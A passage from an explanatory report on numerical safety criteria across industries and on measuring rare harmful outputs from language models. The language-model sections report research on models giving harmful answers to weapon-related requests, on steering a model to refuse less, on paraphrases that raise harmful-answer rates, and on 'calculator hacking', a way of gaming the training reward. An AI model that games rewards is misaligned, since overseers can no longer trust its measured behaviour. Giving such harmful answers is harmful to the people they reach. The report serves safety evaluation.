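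The rule could still apply indirectly if analysts replaced a slow simulation with a surrogate. Error would then come from both the sampling of accident conditions and the surrogate's own mistakes. If each had a separate 95/95 limit, the combination would guarantee only 90% coverage with 90% confidence. Analysts could restore 95/95 by requiring 97.5% coverage with 97.5% confidence for each. By the zero-failure formula, checking the surrogate would then take 146 runs of the original simulation.

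That is more than the 59 runs analysts would need without a surrogate. A surrogate therefore saves computation only if they reuse it for many questions about the same range of conditions or can prove a strict limit on its error.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and sets no numerical limit on errors. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. The wording fits a statistical criterion, but each provider chooses its own ε. A provider could also submit a strict proof as part of its evidence.

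The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards to add detail to the EU AI Act. A universal error limit seems unlikely, because the Act covers uses as different as exam grading and medical devices. Levy and Perl's proposal, in which an authority publishes a maximum failure rate in advance, would fit more easily into rules for a single industry.

The main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

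The EU AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules take the Act's requirements into account. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response and expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety.

### The criteria side by side

In medicine, FDA's tiered rule for continuous glucose monitors is the clearest numerical example. Like most of the limits below, it does not mention neural networks. Only EASA's guidance, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI Act deal specifically with AI.

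| Domain | Criterion | Level | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: failures | statistical, 10^-3 to 10^-9 per flight hour | aircraft function | worse effects must be rarer | AMC 25.1309 |
| Aviation: navigation (RNP 1) | tiered, 95% of flight time within 1 nautical mile and an alert if the risk of exceeding 2 is above 10^-5 | aircraft and pilot | keeps aircraft clear of terrain and each other | *Performance-based Navigation Manual* |
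| Aviation: neural networks | mainly statistical, no fixed rate; levels A and B excluded | network and surrounding software | little experience in service | EASA |
| Road: hardware | statistical, below 10^-8 per hour at the highest level | electronic hardware | parts fail at random | ISO 26262 |
| Road: emergency braking | statistical, at most 10% of car-to-car test runs fail | whole vehicle | allows for variation between runs | UN Regulation 152 |
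| Road: automated driving | statistical, 10^-7 deaths per hour (indicative) | whole vehicle | comparison with existing transport | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
| Road: AI components | safety argument for each project, no fixed rate | AI component in the vehicle | no general requirements are possible | ISO/PAS 8800, quoted by Critical Systems Labs |
| Nuclear power | statistical, 95% probability with 95% confidence | simulated plant in an accident | the accident itself is rare | 10 CFR 50.46 and its guidance |
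| Medicine: glucose monitors | tiered, with some readings forbidden outright | finished device | patients and pumps dose insulin from the readings | FDA |
| High-risk AI in the EU | "appropriate" accuracy, thresholds set by the provider | AI system | one law covers many uses | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 |

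## Language models: strict and statistical limits on unwanted text

Almost every limit so far applies to a number, but a language model produces text. It computes the probability that each token, or short piece of text, in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. Unlike the networks in earlier sections, a language model can therefore give both acceptable and unacceptable answers to the same prompt.

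The permitted range for text is a set of acceptable strings. Some sets are easy to define exactly, such as valid dates or programs that compile. Nobody can list every string that would help someone make a weapon, so developers use a classifier, often another language model. The classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose one answer in a million is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The measured rate of dangerous answers would then be about 1,000 times too high, and a person checking the flagged answers would read about 1,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one.

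### Forcing valid text

If software can check exactly whether a string is acceptable, it can also restrict the model to acceptable strings, which is called constrained decoding. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines a token v as valid after a text x if some continuation y makes xvy an acceptable string. At each step, the software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and samples from the valid ones.

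Masking works for any model, as does clamping a numeric output. The guarantee requires correct masking software and a length limit that lets the answer finish, because an answer cut off early may be only the beginning of a valid string.

The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is right. Suppose a model in a vehicle may answer only "brake", "hold" or "coast", and gives these words probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%. The other 96% goes to answers such as "I can't see the road". Masking removes this warning, and the vehicle then brakes with a probability of 50%.

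Masking can also make answers worse. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, but only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all its continuations after B are. If the software discarded invalid answers and tried again, about 8% of the accepted answers would start with A. With masking, 90% do, because the software checks only that some valid continuation exists. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck, 2026) reduces this bias by adjusting the token probabilities according to how likely each choice is to lead to a valid ending. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to work within the grammar, which raised quality scores by an average of 9.8 points.

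*ChopChop* (2025) goes beyond grammar by checking at each step whether any program that starts with the current text could still meet a formal specification. According to *AGDecode* (2026), such semantic methods are much more complex and slower than grammar checks. They also need a specification that a computer can test, which exists for "this program never adds a number to a word" but not for "this medical advice is sound".

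### Proved limits on a probability

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt meets a constraint when nothing forces it to comply. The constraint can be any yes-or-no test that a computer can run, as long as text that fails the test would still fail after any continuation. For example, "contains no delete command" qualifies. "Is a complete date" does not, because "2024" fails but can be continued to "2024-10-15", which passes. Changing the test to "can still become a date" solves this problem.

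The method is branch and bound applied to text:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Take the most probable unfinished answer and run the model once to get the probability of every next token.
3. Discard each continuation that breaks the constraint and keep the others.
4. Add up the probabilities of the finished answers to get the lower limit. Add those of the unfinished ones to get the upper limit.
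5. Repeat from step 2 until the limits are close enough or the computing budget runs out.

In Suresh and colleagues' illustration, a model with a 16-token vocabulary has to write a command that lists files, without deleting anything, changing permissions or opening the password file. The model has a 10% probability of starting with a forbidden token and a 1% probability of ending its answer immediately, so after one run the probability of an acceptable answer is known to be between 1% and 90%. After ten runs, it is known to be between 70% and 80%. Drawing ten complete answers and adding up the probabilities of the different ones takes 34 runs and gives limits of 44.8% and 93%.

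They tested four models with up to 100 runs per prompt. The models had to solve 100 maths problems, complete 100 prompts asking for a named person's email address, and continue 204 pieces of code after an instruction designed to encourage insecure programming. The table counts an email or code prompt as risky if the method proved that the model breaks the constraint more than 10% of the time. The figures in brackets are for repeated sampling with the same number of runs.

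| Model | Correct maths answers | Risky email prompts | Risky code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% to 35.6% | 67 (15) | 68 (9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.5% to 43.9% | 68 (20) | 53 (1) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.4% to 42.6% | 66 (16) | 86 (2) |
| Llama3.3-70B | 43.5% to 45.4% | 69 (18) | 50 (0) |

Suresh and colleagues rank the models on maths by their lower limits. The limits prove that Llama3.3-70B beats Qwen3-30B-A3B, but not that it beats Qwen2.5-14B, because their ranges overlap.

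These are strict bounds on a probability. They need no δ, but they don't guarantee that any particular answer is acceptable. They hold only for the prompts tested and for one way of sampling tokens. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, would change the bounds. The code results also depend on a detector that looks for known insecure patterns, so the proof covers what the detector flags, not whether the code is secure.

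BEAVER is better at proving that a model is risky than that it is safe. The answers in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. If a model had two equally likely choices at each of 32 tokens, there would be about 4.3 billion possible answers. Even if all of them were acceptable, BEAVER would have to complete nearly all of them to prove a violation rate below one in a million.

### What a small rate means at a billion answers a day

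At a rate of one in a million, a service that gives a billion answers a day would still produce 1,000 unacceptable ones daily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At the same rate, that would mean over 2,500 unacceptable answers a day.

| Unacceptable answers | Number at a billion answers a day | Test answers needed, with no failures, for 95% confidence |
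|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million a day | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 a day | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 a day | 3 billion |
| 1 in 365 billion | 1 a year | 1.1 trillion |

The last row would take three years of the service's entire traffic. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low to appear in ordinary tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this field as still at an early stage.

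### Estimating what a test is too small to show

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make a model output a particular next token. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, then limited each of four estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

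Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the samples and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose an output has a probability of one in 100,000, so 500 ordinary samples would probably not include it. If a changed input distribution raises the probability to 1%, the output appears about five times in 500 samples. Each appearance counts as 1/1,000, because the change made the output 1,000 times more likely. The estimate is therefore 5 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 100,000, which matches the original probability.

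The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. One split each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. The other fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does with a classifier's confidence. It was barely more accurate than using one well-chosen estimate for every token, which is further reason to doubt that a normal curve can establish very low failure rates.

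Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and estimates zero. Their method splits the event into stages, so that a probability of one in a billion becomes, for example, nine successive steps of one in ten. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton's rule penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. Under rules like that, the recombination method could win because it tends to overestimate. The staged method often won when both errors counted about equally.

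Wu and Hilton concede that single tokens are unrealistic, since a filter could block them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers instead in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

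They also asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to bypass the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B, so if it is about equally reliable on both models, Llama-3.1-8B did answer most of the 74% harmfully.

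One paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the same request worded differently.

Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers without building an unsafe version of it. Their software pauses while the model is writing, copies the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weight given to each answer so that the estimate stays correct on average, although a single run can still miss the harmful answers. Developers can reuse the same answers if they change the definition of harm.

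### Forecasting from a smaller test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict how likely the worst query among tens of thousands was to produce a harmful answer. They measured this probability for each test query, then extrapolated from the ten highest values. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

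The extrapolation assumes a regular pattern in the exponents. If the worst of 100 queries has a 10^-8 probability of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4, the exponent has halved. The method would then predict 10^-2 for the worst of 10,000 and 10^-1 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore anticipate the risk even if no test query had produced a harmful answer.

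The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence for each. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In a smaller, more realistic test that counted any answer containing a key ingredient or term, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

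Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the pattern could change over that range. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show whether the forecasts hold when users ask for different things.

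OpenAI now predicts how often a new model will misbehave and compares the predictions with real traffic, as part of a safety review that also includes targeted tests (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). In the method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the team takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team repeats the count on the new model's own conversations.

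Across about 1.3 million conversations, predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many.

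The cause was mostly a test environment that didn't reproduce the production system closely enough, not a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment but can't control what users ask.

### Which rates developers accept

Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. This is a limit of the test, not a rate OpenAI calls acceptable. At a billion answers a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur almost 30,000 times daily. The measured rate of calculator hacking was much higher than predicted, so it does not show that OpenAI had accepted that rate in advance. The team says only that such estimates can inform the decision to release a model.

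Jones and colleagues treat the gravest harms differently because, for high-stakes risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". One of their measures is the probability of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment. Keeping that probability below 1% over a billion independent answers requires a rate of no more than about one harmful answer in 100 billion. None of the experiments above comes close to establishing such a low rate for a large model's full range of prompts.

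The EU's AI Act doesn't supply the missing number either, and leaves the thresholds for high-risk systems to each provider. A developer can still apply a strict limit to what a model does, even if its text meets only a statistical one. For example, a customer service model could write freely while ordinary software refuses any refund above $50. Some customers would get wrong or rude answers, but no wording could produce a larger refund through that software.
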